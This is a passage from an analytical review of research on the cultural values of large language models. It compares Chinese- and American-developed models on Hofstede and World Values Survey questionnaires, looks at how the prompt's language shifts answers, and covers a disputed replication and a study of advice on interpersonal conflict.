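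This could happen if the Chinese respondents differed from one another more than the Americans did, because no single set of priorities, even the Chinese average, would then fit many of them well. That variation would make every model look more American, whatever its values. It cannot fully explain the models' results, because each of the 20 models leaned towards Americans much more than the Chinese average did. But a measure that separates the two nations so poorly might miss a small shift by Chinese models towards Chinese people, so the questionnaire is weak evidence that developer origin makes no difference.

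The World Values Survey items separate the two nations better, but they have little to do with hierarchy or directness. Haslett and colleagues removed each item in turn and recalculated the similarities to see which ones produced the American lean. On the four items that contributed most, the models and the Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and found corporal punishment and illegally claiming government benefits less justifiable. The Chinese models were, on average, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

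On the moral questionnaire, only care contributed to the lean towards the Americans. Removing its six statements reduced the gap by .056, about a third. The models and the Americans rated care above every other concern, while the Chinese respondents gave it only average ratings. Removing authority or loyalty widened the gap, by .028 and .015 respectively, so the statements closest to hierarchy and collectivism reduced the models' lean towards the Americans. Removing either set also made the models more similar to people in general, so they matched neither country especially well on these subjects.

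Hofstede's questionnaire comes closer to the junior employee's situation in the meeting, because it asks directly about bosses and subordinates.

### Hofstede's questionnaire

The current version of the questionnaire has 24 questions, four for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave it to two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They asked the questions in English and in Chinese, and gave the models an American persona, a Chinese persona or no nationality. They ran the survey 20 times for each of the 36 combinations of model, language and persona.

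Hofstede's formula for power distance is:

35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

Each m is the average answer, from 1 to 5, to the question with that number, and C is a constant. The four questions are:

- Question 2: how important it is to have a boss one can respect, where 1 is most important.
- Question 7: how important it is that one's boss consults one about decisions involving one's work, on the same scale.
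- Question 20: how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, from 1 (never) to 5 (always).
- Question 23: whether organisations should avoid at all cost giving a subordinate two bosses, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).

The score rises when respondents care more about having a boss they can respect than about being consulted, when they say subordinates are often afraid to disagree, and when they object to having two bosses. As an invented example, suppose the averages are 1.5 for question 2, 2.0 for question 7, 3.2 for question 20 and 2.4 for question 23, with C set to 15, as in the study. The score is 35 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.8 + 15 = 52.5, which is closer to the United States (40) than to China (80). If the average for question 20 rises by one point, the score becomes 77.5, almost the same as China's.

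Luther and Brown calculated scores for all six dimensions in this way, then added up the absolute differences between each model's scores and each country's. The table gives these total distances for prompts that named no nationality. A lower number means a closer match.

| Model | To US, asked in English | To China, asked in English | To US, asked in Chinese | To China, asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
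| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.5 | 298.5 | 119.5 | 233.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.25 | 245.25 | 145.25 | 195.75 |
| GPT-4 | 191.75 | 127.75 | 185.25 | 227.75 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 215.5 | 136.5 | 186.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155.0 | 240.0 | 182.75 | 89.25 |
| GPT-5 | 76.75 | 222.75 | 98.5 | 213.0 |

Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China, whether asked in English or Chinese. Only two American models were closer to China, GPT-4 when asked in English and GPT-4.1 when asked in Chinese. Adding a Chinese persona did not bring either DeepSeek model closer to China than to the United States. The closest match to the United States in the whole study, at 63.25, was DeepSeek-V3 answering in Chinese as an average person from China.

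Most of each total comes from dimensions other than hierarchy. When asked in English, DeepSeek-V3 was 230 points further from China than from the United States. Power distance, the hierarchy dimension, accounts for 40 of those points and individualism for 71. Most of the rest comes from long-term orientation (thrift and persistence) and indulgence (how freely people may enjoy themselves).

The distances also imply that Luther and Brown used Hofstede's original individualism scores. With the revised scores, DeepSeek-V3 would still be much closer to the United States (99.5 points away) than to China (275.5).

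### Whether the method suits a language model

To make sure the models answered, Luther and Brown reworded some of the questions. "Are you a happy person?" became a question about whether the average person is happy. Each prompt also told the model that it was an average person answering a survey. The answers could therefore reflect what a model has learned about typical people, which may have little to do with what it would advise. The question about contradicting a boss has this problem even in its original form, because it is about how often subordinates are afraid to do so, not whether they should. A model that answers that most employees are afraid would score higher on power distance even if it always advised them to speak up.

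The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 2 so that the answers would vary as people's do. But 20 random answers from one model are not like answers from 20 people with different jobs and upbringings. The setting also didn't always produce variety. DeepSeek-V3 scored exactly 57.5 on uncertainty avoidance in all six combinations of language and persona.

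Randomness alone would not explain the American lean, though. A model that picked every answer at random would average about 3 on each question, so the differences in the formulas would cancel out and leave only the constants. With Luther and Brown's constants, such a model would be 187 points from the United States and 192 from China, whereas DeepSeek-V3 is 68.5 points from the United States and 298.5 from China.

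The constant is a more serious problem, because the researchers chose it. For power distance, they picked the value that made the lowest of their 36 scores 0 and the highest 100. The choice doesn't change the difference between two models' scores, but it affects which country each model appears to match. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 43 in English, close to the American score of 40. If the constant had been 35 instead of 15, the model would have scored 63, closer to China's 80 than to the American score.

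Geert Hofstede designed his *Values Survey Module* to compare matched samples from two or more societies, meaning groups of people who are alike in everything but nationality. In such comparisons, the constant in the survey's scoring formulas cancels out. The conditions of use restrict the survey to matched samples, rule out comparing individuals, and warn against using it on a single group. Luther and Brown compared models with published country scores, but did not have Chinese and American respondents answer the same reworded questions as the models.

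Such a control might not have produced the expected scores. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) gave three of the questionnaire's scales to 22,863 people, most of them students, in 57 countries. The resulting scores correlated with the official ones at only 0.17 for power distance and 0.23 for individualism.

Gerlach and Eriksson also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether answers to the questions in a scale rise and fall together. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. The four power distance questions had an alpha of −0.71, so countries that scored high on some of them tended to score low on others. If people's answers don't reproduce their countries' official scores, matching one of those scores is weak evidence about a model's culture.

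Luther and Brown's results also changed when they repeated the exercise in *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), running each survey 50 times with slightly different constants and a broader set of models. DeepSeek-V3.1's distance from the United States fell from 76 to 52, while DeepSeek-V3's rose from 69 to 98. DeepSeek-V3's power distance score dropped from 32.5 to 16.6, despite a slightly higher constant.

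DeepSeek-V3.1 was the closest of the eight models to the United States, and both DeepSeek models were more than 250 points from China. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, both American, were closer to China than to the United States. The individual scores are too unstable to rank the models by how hierarchical they are, but it is still reasonable to conclude that developer origin did not predict the answers to this questionnaire.

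### Other surveys of values

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) found similar results when it used ten survey questions to place models on the Inglehart-Welzel map. One axis of this map runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, which stress personal freedom and tolerance. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Ten of the twelve models answered enough questions to be placed. These included four Chinese models, Yi-6B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. All ten fell in the self-expression half, where earlier work had placed OpenAI's models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The Chinese models scored between 1.81 and 3.38 on the self-expression axis, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o and 1.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

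That makes every Chinese model in the test more "Western" than Claude on this axis, but the order may not mean much. Giving the prompt a friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units, which is farther than any Chinese model was from Claude. In 42 percent of model-question pairs, answers varied more with rewording and repetition than they did between models, though the question about respect for authority was one of the more stable ones. Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, so they could not tell whether the Chinese models would have answered differently in Chinese.

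*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten frontier models and reports that the American and Chinese ones behaved almost identically, both on the Schwartz questionnaire that Segerer used and when choosing what to do in described situations. The models' answers closely matched the average answers of 47 people (r = 0.91 on the questionnaire). Because the human sample was so small and the match so close, the study is better evidence that the models resemble one another than that they resemble Americans in particular.

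In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked models to answer as people of a given country, sex, age and education. The worst match between any model and any country was between Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, and Chinese respondents. But the test was a single question about the importance of God in one's life, and the model is very small. About half of the Chinese respondents gave the lowest answer, so a model that usually chose the middle of the scale would match them badly whatever it had learned about their values.

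### How both sets of results can be true

The studies disagree partly because their questions differ. Karinshak and colleagues found their clearest difference in in-group loyalty, while Haslett and colleagues found that much of the lean toward American answers came from questions about care and sexual morality. A model can be closer to Chinese people on one of these subjects and to Americans on another.

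*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared how DeepSeek and four American models (Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok) rated the acceptability of various kinds of behaviour. In Mandarin, DeepSeek was stricter than the American models about dilemmas involving institutions (an average of 2.36 against 2.84) but more lenient about dilemmas between individuals (2.12 against 1.79). A second study with different scenarios replicated the institutional result, but did not clearly replicate the one for individuals. A researcher who used only the institutional dilemmas would have concluded that DeepSeek was stricter overall.

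Prompt language also affects the size of the gap. In the same experiment, the gap on institutional dilemmas was 0.48 with Mandarin prompts and 0.23 with English prompts. Luther and Brown's power distance scores also show how much the language can change a comparison.

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.5 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.0 | 30.25 |
| GPT-4 | 57.5 | 0.0 |
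| GPT-4o | 36.75 | 65.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.25 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 10.75 |

On the same questionnaire, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 32 points higher than GPT-4.1 in English, which made the Chinese model look more hierarchical, but 63 points lower in Chinese. When each model answered in its developer's language, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 19 points higher. GPT-4.1's score rose 82 points from English to Chinese, twice the difference between the United States and China, which is another reason not to rely on a score from four questions.

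Studies that ask the same questions in the same language can still reach different conclusions, because some compare a Chinese model's answers with an American model's and others compare them with those of Chinese and American people. When asked in English, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 20 points higher than GPT-5 on power distance, but its score was 3 points from the American score and 37 from the Chinese one. A researcher could correctly report either that the Chinese model was more hierarchical than the American one or that it answered like an American.

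Chinese models can also answer more like Americans on collectivism. In the home-language averages from Negru and colleagues, the Chinese models were slightly more collectivist than the American ones, but their individualism score of about 53 out of 100 was closer to the American public's 60 than to the Chinese public's 43. This comparison is only an illustration, because the models and the people answered different questions.

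A model can be closer to Americans without being like most of them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared the value profiles of models and people and found that models from different countries clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. It also found that countries differed mainly in how common each of five types of person was. A model that resembled one open-minded type would therefore look closer to whichever country had more people of that type, even if most people there were nothing like the model.

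## Whether the language of the question changes the answer

The questionnaires described so far don't show whether the same model would give the junior employee different advice about the faulty schedule in Chinese than in English. In Luther and Brown's study, switching to Chinese sharply raised GPT-4.1's power distance score but lowered GPT-4's, while Haslett and colleagues found that language had only small effects on moral judgements. The best-known test of whether language changes a model's answers appeared in a psychology journal in 2025, and two language researchers disputed it a few months later.

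### GPT and Ernie in English and Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave a set of established psychological measures in English and Chinese to a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and to Baidu's Ernie 3.5. For each measure they collected 100 answers in each language, resetting the model each time so that one answer could not influence the next.

Four of the seven tasks measured social orientation, or whether the answers reflected an independent or an interdependent view of the self. In three of these, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*. In the fourth, they chose from pairs of circles, some separate and some almost completely overlapping, to represent a person's relationship with family, friends or colleagues. More overlap indicated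 a more interdependent view of the self.

The other three tasks concerned cognitive style. People with an analytic style explain behaviour by personal traits and rely on formal logic, while people with a holistic style give more weight to circumstances. The tasks, as described by Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, were:

- Attribution: the models read short stories about someone's behaviour and rated how far personality or the situation had caused it.
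- Logic: the models judged arguments that are valid but absurd. If everything made of plants is healthy, and cigarettes are made of plants, then cigarettes are healthy.
- Prediction: the models estimated the chance of a change, such as two kindergarteners who fight becoming lovers as adults.

Both models gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese. They chose circles that overlapped more, attributed more to the situation, rejected the cigarette argument more often and rated change as more likely. They were also more likely to answer "it depends", or to give a range when the question called for one number.

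Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Researchers usually express such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within each group. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When one model answers the same questions 100 times, its answers may hardly vary, so a small difference between languages can produce a large d. For example, if the English answers average 4.9 on a 7-point scale and the Chinese answers 5.1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each language, d is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8.

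The researchers also asked GPT to help an insurance company choose between two slogans, "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance" and "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance". GPT leaned towards the personal slogan in English and the family slogan in Chinese. That could reflect a more collectivist outlook in Chinese, or it could be ordinary marketing sense, because a company that asks in Chinese probably sells to Chinese customers.

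A further experiment fits the second reading. When Lu and colleagues told the models in English, "You are an average person born and living in China", the answers became more interdependent and holistic, much like the answers in Chinese. A Chinese question may therefore work partly as a clue about who is asking. The researchers call these results exploratory and attribute the language effect to cultural patterns in the training text. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could only have learned from text what the clue implies.

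### A reply with eight models

Sun and Wang (2025) objected in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* that two models and 4 to 12 items per task are too few to support a general claim, and that Lu and colleagues had not published their items or prompts. Many items from standard scales are online, so a model's answers might partly reproduce published material.

Sun and Wang therefore wrote new items, adapted from the scales that the original article cites. In each experiment, they gave 30 to 60 of these items to four American models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 4.5 and Qwen3-30B). The table shows how the average answer changed when the items were in Chinese instead of English.

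| Task | Scale | Average change, all models | Models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a social situation improves | 0 to 1 | +0.005 | DeepSeek +0.025, Qwen +0.015 |
| Causes of someone's behaviour | 1 to 7 | +0.02 | Qwen +0.57, GPT −0.18, Ernie −0.18 |
| Whether to accept an argument | Yes or no | 0 | None |
| Future of a relationship | 1 to 7 | −0.004 | Kimi −0.30, GPT +0.23 |

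The overall effect of language was close to zero in every experiment. Adding a sentence about how people often grow and change to the first task raised the ratings by 0.165, about thirty times as much as switching the language did. Developer origin had no consistent effect either. Sun and Wang concluded that the original findings came from particular models and tasks rather than a stable cultural tendency.

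The results don't support the stronger conclusion that language makes no difference. Of the 24 comparisons in the three rating tasks, one for each model on each task, seven were significant at the usual threshold, where chance alone would produce about one. But the changes went in different directions, not in the uniform way that the original article would predict. On the causes of behaviour, Qwen's ratings rose by more than half a point while GPT's and Ernie's fell, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

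The two teams' effect sizes are also hard to compare. Ernie's change of 0.18 points on the causes of behaviour has a d of only 0.17, because Sun and Wang's ratings varied by about a point from one item to the next. With the earlier example's standard deviation of 0.25, the same change would have a d of 0.7. So shifts of similar size could give Lu and colleagues a medium or large effect and Sun and Wang a negligible one.

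Sun and Wang first sent their criticism to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original article. By their account, the journal declined it because it neither clarified the study nor challenged its conclusions strongly enough. That editorial judgement doesn't settle who is right. Dolan's interview with Zhang and Lu, published three months after the reply, does not mention it. In the interview, Zhang and Lu said they expected similar patterns in other models but cautioned against generalising from the two versions they had tested.

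### How the reply could have missed an effect

The clearest problem is in the experiment on causes of behaviour. Sun and Wang told the models, in both languages, to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had already found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones. If that is right, the instruction would have removed most of the difference the experiment was supposed to detect.

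The scoring of that experiment could also hide an effect. The models rated four statements about each story, some blaming the person's character and some blaming outside pressure. The researchers report a single average change for each model, without explaining whether they reversed the scores for one kind of statement. If they simply averaged all the ratings, a model that blamed character one point less and outside pressure one point more in Chinese would show no change.

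The printed instructions also make the answers more alike. They told the models not to assume anything about cultural background and to choose the neutral rating of 4 when a story lacked detail. Each explanation also had to weigh personal factors against environmental ones, so even the English prompt brings up the situation. These instructions are sensible for getting careful answers, but they suppress the unprompted assumptions that a test of defaults should reveal. Sun and Wang got similar results with a second prompt that left out the opening description of a psychology experiment, but that prompt kept the task instructions.

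Requiring a written reason was meant to make the models deliberate, but it may have had less effect than intended. The printed format puts the score before the reason. A language model writes its answer in order, so unless it reasons privately beforehand, the explanation cannot affect the score.

Sun and Wang set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable answer nearly every time. This can hide a real shift between languages. For example, a model that gives a rating of 5 a probability of 90 percent in English and 60 percent in Chinese will answer 5 in both. The setting can also exaggerate a tiny shift, since a small change around 50 percent can flip the answer. It does not explain why the teams disagree, because Sun and Wang list a temperature of 0 for the original study too.

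The two studies also measured different things. Sun and Wang describe their first experiment as a replication of the three questionnaires on collectivism, but the sample item they print is about how likely it is that two people in a disagreement will get on better over time. That has little to do with whether someone should respect a group's decision. Only a small additional test, with four items using the overlapping circles, closely matches the original measures of social orientation. In that test, only Ernie's choices changed with the language, as they had in the original study.

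Finally, every model in the reply was newer than those in the original study. Sun and Wang did not rerun their items on the old versions of GPT and Ernie, so their results could mean that the original effect was fragile or that later training weakened it.

### Why a colleague is always late

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and Ernie 4.5. They gave each model eight tasks in both languages, 100 times per language, at a temperature of 1. Some tasks involved pictures, which separate image generators from OpenAI and Baidu drew.

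The task most like workplace advice describes a team with an important project and a member who keeps turning up late. The models rated ten possible reasons for the lateness, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score for individual causes and another for collective ones. A manager might speak to the latecomer if the cause is individual, but change how the team works if it is collective. Earlier research with people found that North Americans blame the individual more than East Asians do.

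The effect of language went in the same direction. In Chinese, the models' average for individual causes fell from 4.74 to 4.68, and their average for collective causes rose from 2.93 to 3.05. Both changes are statistically significant but small (d = 0.23 and 0.34). In either language, the average for individual causes was much higher than the average for collective causes, by about 1.7 points.

The average also combines two models that behaved differently. The table gives each model's scores for individual causes and for a task in which it chose which two of three things go together. Given a seagull, the sky and a dog, someone who thinks in relationships pairs the seagull with the sky, while someone who thinks in categories pairs it with the dog. Higher scores on this task mean more pairing by relationship, which earlier studies found more often among East Asians.

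| Task and model | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Individual causes, Ernie 4.5 | 4.84 | 4.66 |
| Individual causes, GPT-4o | 4.65 | 4.70 |
| Pairing by relationship, Ernie 4.5 | 6.78 | 5.30 |
| Pairing by relationship, GPT-4o | 7.30 | 8.90 |

On the late colleague question, only Ernie changed significantly with the language. On the pairing task, both models changed a good deal but in opposite directions, so their average was nearly the same in English (7.04) and Chinese (7.10). Hu and colleagues correctly report no significant effect of language on this average, but each model separately showed a clear effect.

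The wording could explain the small shift in answers about the late colleague. In the English version, a coworker called "Z" "consistently" arrives late at a company. The Chinese version is set in a *danwei*, a general word for a workplace that is strongly associated with state employers. The coworker who is "often" late there is Xiao Li, or "young Li", a familiar name for a junior colleague. Readers might reasonably judge the named colleague who is often late less harshly than the anonymous one who is consistently late. Each task had only one prompt per language, so the study can't separate the effect of Chinese from the effect of these wording choices.

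The study also can't establish that a model's country of origin affects its answers, because it compares one Chinese model with one American model. Ernie scored higher than GPT-4o on collective causes, 3.17 against 2.81, which is a large difference (d = 1.14). But Ernie also scored slightly higher on individual causes, so it may give higher ratings to explanations of any kind.

### The claim of a uniform cheerful assistant

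Hu and colleagues propose that post-training makes models cheerful and helpful, which conceals any cultural differences underneath. They call this "service persona camouflage". Their main evidence comes from asking models to imagine being a person and rate how often they would ideally have each of 39 feelings. Americans usually value excitement more than Chinese people do, and calm less, but the models rated both highly. When asked in English, Ernie gave calm positive feelings the maximum score of 5 in all 100 runs.

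The maximum scores don't show that post-training caused them. The question asks how often someone would like to feel calm in an ideal world, and "as often as possible" is a natural answer. Any model that reasoned this way would reach the top of the scale, with or without a cheerful personality. The researchers tested only finished assistants, so they couldn't test the explanation by comparing each assistant with its base model.

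The models also differed from each other. On the same task, Ernie rated excited feelings as more desirable than GPT-4o did (4.65 versus 4.00). When the researchers asked the models to describe their ideal state in their own words, Ernie used an average of 1.88 excited words and 4.02 calm ones, compared with 0.06 and 0.71 for GPT-4o. If post-training had given both models the same cheerful manner, the similarity should have been clearest in their own writing. The results fit the narrower claim that rating scales for pleasant feelings leave little room for differences to appear.

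Hu and colleagues have better support for their warning that the amount a model writes can look like a cultural trait. They counted the background objects the models mentioned when describing a picture, because Japanese participants in an earlier study had mentioned more of them than Americans had. The models mentioned more in English (10.90) than in Chinese (10.06). The researchers suggest that English prompts simply bring out more detailed answers.

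### More languages and newer models

Later and larger tests suggest that naming a country changes a model's answers more than switching the language does. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey to ten models in eleven languages, with native speakers correcting the translations. Both the language and a stated cultural perspective affected the answers, but stating the perspective brought them closer to those of people in that country than changing the language did. Doing both brought them no closer than stating the perspective in English. With every prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

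The language of a question can also suggest where the user lives. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates this clue from the effect of the language itself by comparing questions in the user's language with English questions that name the user's country. Naming the country had a large effect on all three models tested. With the country fixed, using the local language made Claude slightly more collectivist and Gemini less collectivist. The direction of the language effect also varied by model in Sun and Wang's results.

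*Do frontier LLMs still express different values*, a small test of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 models, found that language still affected ratings in 2026. The models rated topics from 0 to 100 for their importance and benefit to society. Ratings of homosexuality and abortion were generally lower in Arabic, while those of gender equality, democracy and free speech stayed fairly stable. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated homosexuality relatively high, although Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey accept it less than Americans do. A rating that changes with the language therefore doesn't necessarily move closer to the views of that language's speakers.

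On other questions, newer evidence suggests that the language changes the answer very little. The Argument put World Values Survey questions to models in six languages, including Chinese. In all six, the models strongly disagreed that men make better leaders than women, and with few exceptions they gave secular, liberal answers. Questions that a model answers firmly and in the same way in every language are a poor test for a language effect. Advice to the junior employee is less settled, because there are good reasons both to speak up and to wait.

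Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* uses real conversations, which avoid the artificial wording of a questionnaire. It covers 309,815 conversations in 20 languages in which users asked one of three Claude models for something subjective. Claude's manner still varied with the language after the company adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions and corrected details more, and most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite and praised people's ideas more. Someone who asks for feedback on a business plan in Hindi may therefore end up thinking better of the plan than someone who asks in Russian.

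That finding is closer to directness than anything in the dispute over GPT and Ernie. Anthropic also found that Claude emphasised different values in Chinese than in English, but it does not know what causes the differences. Its adjustment for topics and stated values may be incomplete, because people who write to Claude in Hindi and in Russian also differ in other ways. The Decoder notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, labelled the values, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out a language bias in those labels.

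### What the dispute settles about questionnaires

Lu and colleagues repeated a few items many times, so their result was not a random fluctuation, but it might not hold for other items. Sun and Wang used more items and models, but they also changed the task, which makes it hard to tell why the effect disappeared. Neither study supports a general rule that models become more collectivist in Chinese. The reply also doesn't show that the original answers were wrong for the versions of GPT and Ernie that produced them.

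A better test would give the original items to the old and new models, without a persona or an instruction to stay neutral. It would use several independent translations of each item, because a single translation can change a scenario as much as using *danwei* or Xiao Li does. It would also report each model's results before averaging them.

Even then, the ratings might not predict the advice a model gives. Lu and colleagues measured agreement with general statements. A model could agree more strongly in Chinese that people should respect their group's decisions but still tell the employee to mention the missing safety tests.

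The language of a question can also affect a model's recommendation more than its judgement. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* tested GPT-4o with a description of a friend with signs of depression, giving the key message in either English or Chinese. GPT-4o rated the depression at 68.2 in English and 66.7 in Chinese, but rated its likelihood of recommending a therapist at 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese.

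## Advice on conflict: confront, redirect or withdraw

In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested the advice that models give about everyday conflicts. They took 600 questions from Interpersonal Skills Stack Exchange, an English-language forum, with 150 each about work, friends, romantic relationships and family. They left out questions tagged with a particular country. In one question, a person wants a teammate to stop replying to other people's emails, and in another, a person wants a father-in-law to stop walking into the house unannounced.

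Eight models were asked these questions in 13 languages, including Chinese. Two are Chinese, both from Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 series, and six are American: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and three sizes of Google's Gemma 4.

### How the test worked

A translation program first produced 32 versions of each question in each of the 12 other languages, then translated each version back into English four times. Won and Hu kept the five versions whose back-translations were closest to the original and chose the most consistent of those.

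Each model then answered in five ways, described here for Chinese:

- English: the model reads the original question and answers in English.
- Native-language generation: the model reads the Chinese question and answers in Chinese, then translates its answer into English for scoring.
- Persona prompt: the model reads the original English question and answers in English, after the instruction "You are a native Chinese speaker".
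- Round trip: the model translates the Chinese question back into English and answers that version in English. This shows how much the translation alone changes.
- Chinese question, English answer: this separates the effect of reading in Chinese from the effect of writing in it.

Every prompt asked for only the direct answer, with no explanation, so the advice may be blunter than chatbots usually give.

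GPT-4o, the model judge, rated the style of each answer from 1 to 5. An answer scored 1 on directness if it only implied its recommendation and 5 if it stated it outright. It scored low on social attunement if it stuck to the task and high if it addressed feelings and the relationship. GPT-4o also rated practical help, such as planning what to do.

In a separate task, each model had to choose one of three actions:

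- Confrontation: address the issue directly with the other person or an authority figure.
- Redirection: take a less direct route, such as reframing the issue, changing the channel of communication or seeking mediation.
- Disengagement: pause, reduce or avoid contact.

Even a polite request to the teammate would count as confrontation here. The categories also overlap, since a private word with the manager after the product launch meeting could count as confrontation or redirection. Won and Hu left this distinction to each model, which might apply it differently in different languages.

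### The boyfriend who didn't mean to

One user's boyfriend says "I didn't mean to" whenever he gets feedback. GPT-5.5 wrote two short speeches for the user to give him, one in Korean and one in English in the persona of a native Korean speaker. Both begin by accepting that he meant no harm. In the Korean one, the user says the problem is the effect of his behaviour and hopes he will hear the feedback as a way to improve the relationship. In the English one, the user tells him to acknowledge the effect "instead of defending yourself" and to take responsibility, and warns that otherwise "we're not solving anything".

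GPT-4o gave the Korean answer 5 for both social attunement and problem solving, and the persona answer 3 for both. When GPT-5.5 had to choose an action, it chose redirection in Korean and confrontation as the persona.

But in the Korean speech the user still raises the problem directly with the boyfriend, which counts as confrontation. The two speeches differ mainly in warmth. The action a model picks therefore doesn't reliably indicate the advice it writes, and a higher rate of redirection could partly reflect advice to have a gentler conversation.

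### How often the models chose confrontation

The eight models chose confrontation 34.1 percent of the time on average when asked the original English questions. The table gives the rates for the other four methods. The East Asian languages are Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and the Germanic languages are German, Dutch and Swedish.

| Method | All 12 languages | East Asian | Germanic |
|---|---|---|---|
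| Round trip, answered in English | 35.4% | 33.0% | 37.2% |
| Question in the language, answer in English | 30.1% | 25.0% | 35.1% |
| Native-language generation | 28.8% | 23.0% | 34.1% |
| Persona prompt | 32.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |

Generating text in the native language lowered the rate by 11 points for the East Asian languages and did not change it for the Germanic ones. The East Asian figure of 23 percent is an average, so the rate for Chinese alone could be higher or lower.

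Most of the drop came from giving the model the question in an East Asian language. Translating the question into the language and back lowered the rate by only about 1 point, to 33.0 percent. Leaving the question in that language lowered it another 8 points, and having the model answer in it lowered it 2 more. This is a clearer language effect than the disputed questionnaires produced. The questions may leave the model more to fill in, since the examples Won and Hu print are only a sentence long. For instance, a model given one in Chinese may answer as if the father-in-law were Chinese.

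In the East Asian languages, the models mostly replaced confrontation with redirection, which rose from 52.0 percent in English to 61.2 percent. Disengagement rose only from 13.9 to 15.8 percent. The models usually recommended dealing with the problem in another way, whereas face-negotiation theory predicts more avoiding in collectivist cultures.

The style of the answers fits the theory less well. The models recommended confrontation less often in the East Asian languages than in English, but their advice also seemed less sensitive to feelings. It scored 0.46 standard deviations lower on social attunement and used fewer tentative words. Translation may explain some of this difference, because GPT-4o scored English translations, which lost any courtesy expressed by a Korean verb ending or a Chinese form of address.

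The topic affected the advice about as much as the language did. Across the 12 languages, the models chose confrontation for 36.6 percent of relationship questions and 32.2 percent of questions about friends, but for only about 24 percent of work and family questions. Someone with a problem at work was most likely to get redirection (62.9 percent).

### What a persona prompt misses

Several of the questionnaire studies used persona prompts, which require no translation. In Won and Hu's test, these prompts were a poor substitute for having the models answer in the native language. The East Asian personas moved the models only a little over halfway from the English rate to the native-language rate. The Germanic personas raised confrontation to 37.0 percent, although answers in Germanic languages had matched the English rate exactly.

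The personas produced the right order, with confrontation least common in East Asian languages and most common in Germanic languages, but they made it more common in every language group. They also used more positive and sociable words but scored lower on social attunement and practical help.

Won and Hu tried two other wordings on 100 of the questions, describing someone who "grew up using" the language or "currently uses" it. Both again produced more confrontation than native-language generation, though the size of the difference varied. One possible reason is that the persona has to answer in English. The instruction doesn't mention a country, so a native Chinese speaker who gives advice in English could be someone living in Vancouver.

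### Chinese and American developers

Won and Hu report each model's results separately, which allows a rough comparison of developers, though that was not their aim. These are the confrontation rates across all 12 languages.

| Model | Developer's country | Round trip, in English | Native-language generation | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 48.9% | 46.3% | 45.4% |
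| GPT-4o | United States | 39.1% | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | China | 36.8% | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 35.2% | 29.4% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | China | 34.6% | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | United States | 26.1% | 25.5% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 38.4% | 19.3% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | United States | 24.1% | 18.7% | 18.0% |

Both Qwen models fall in the middle of the American range. With native-language generation, the Qwen models averaged 29.9 percent and the six American models 28.5 percent. In English, the Qwen models averaged 35.7 percent and the American models 35.3 percent. Google's three Gemma models were almost 28 points apart, so knowing which Gemma someone used would be far more informative than knowing whether the developer was American or Chinese.

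Switching from English to native-language generation lowered the Qwen models' rates by about 6 points, roughly as much as for the two GPT models. Claude's rate fell by 19 points.

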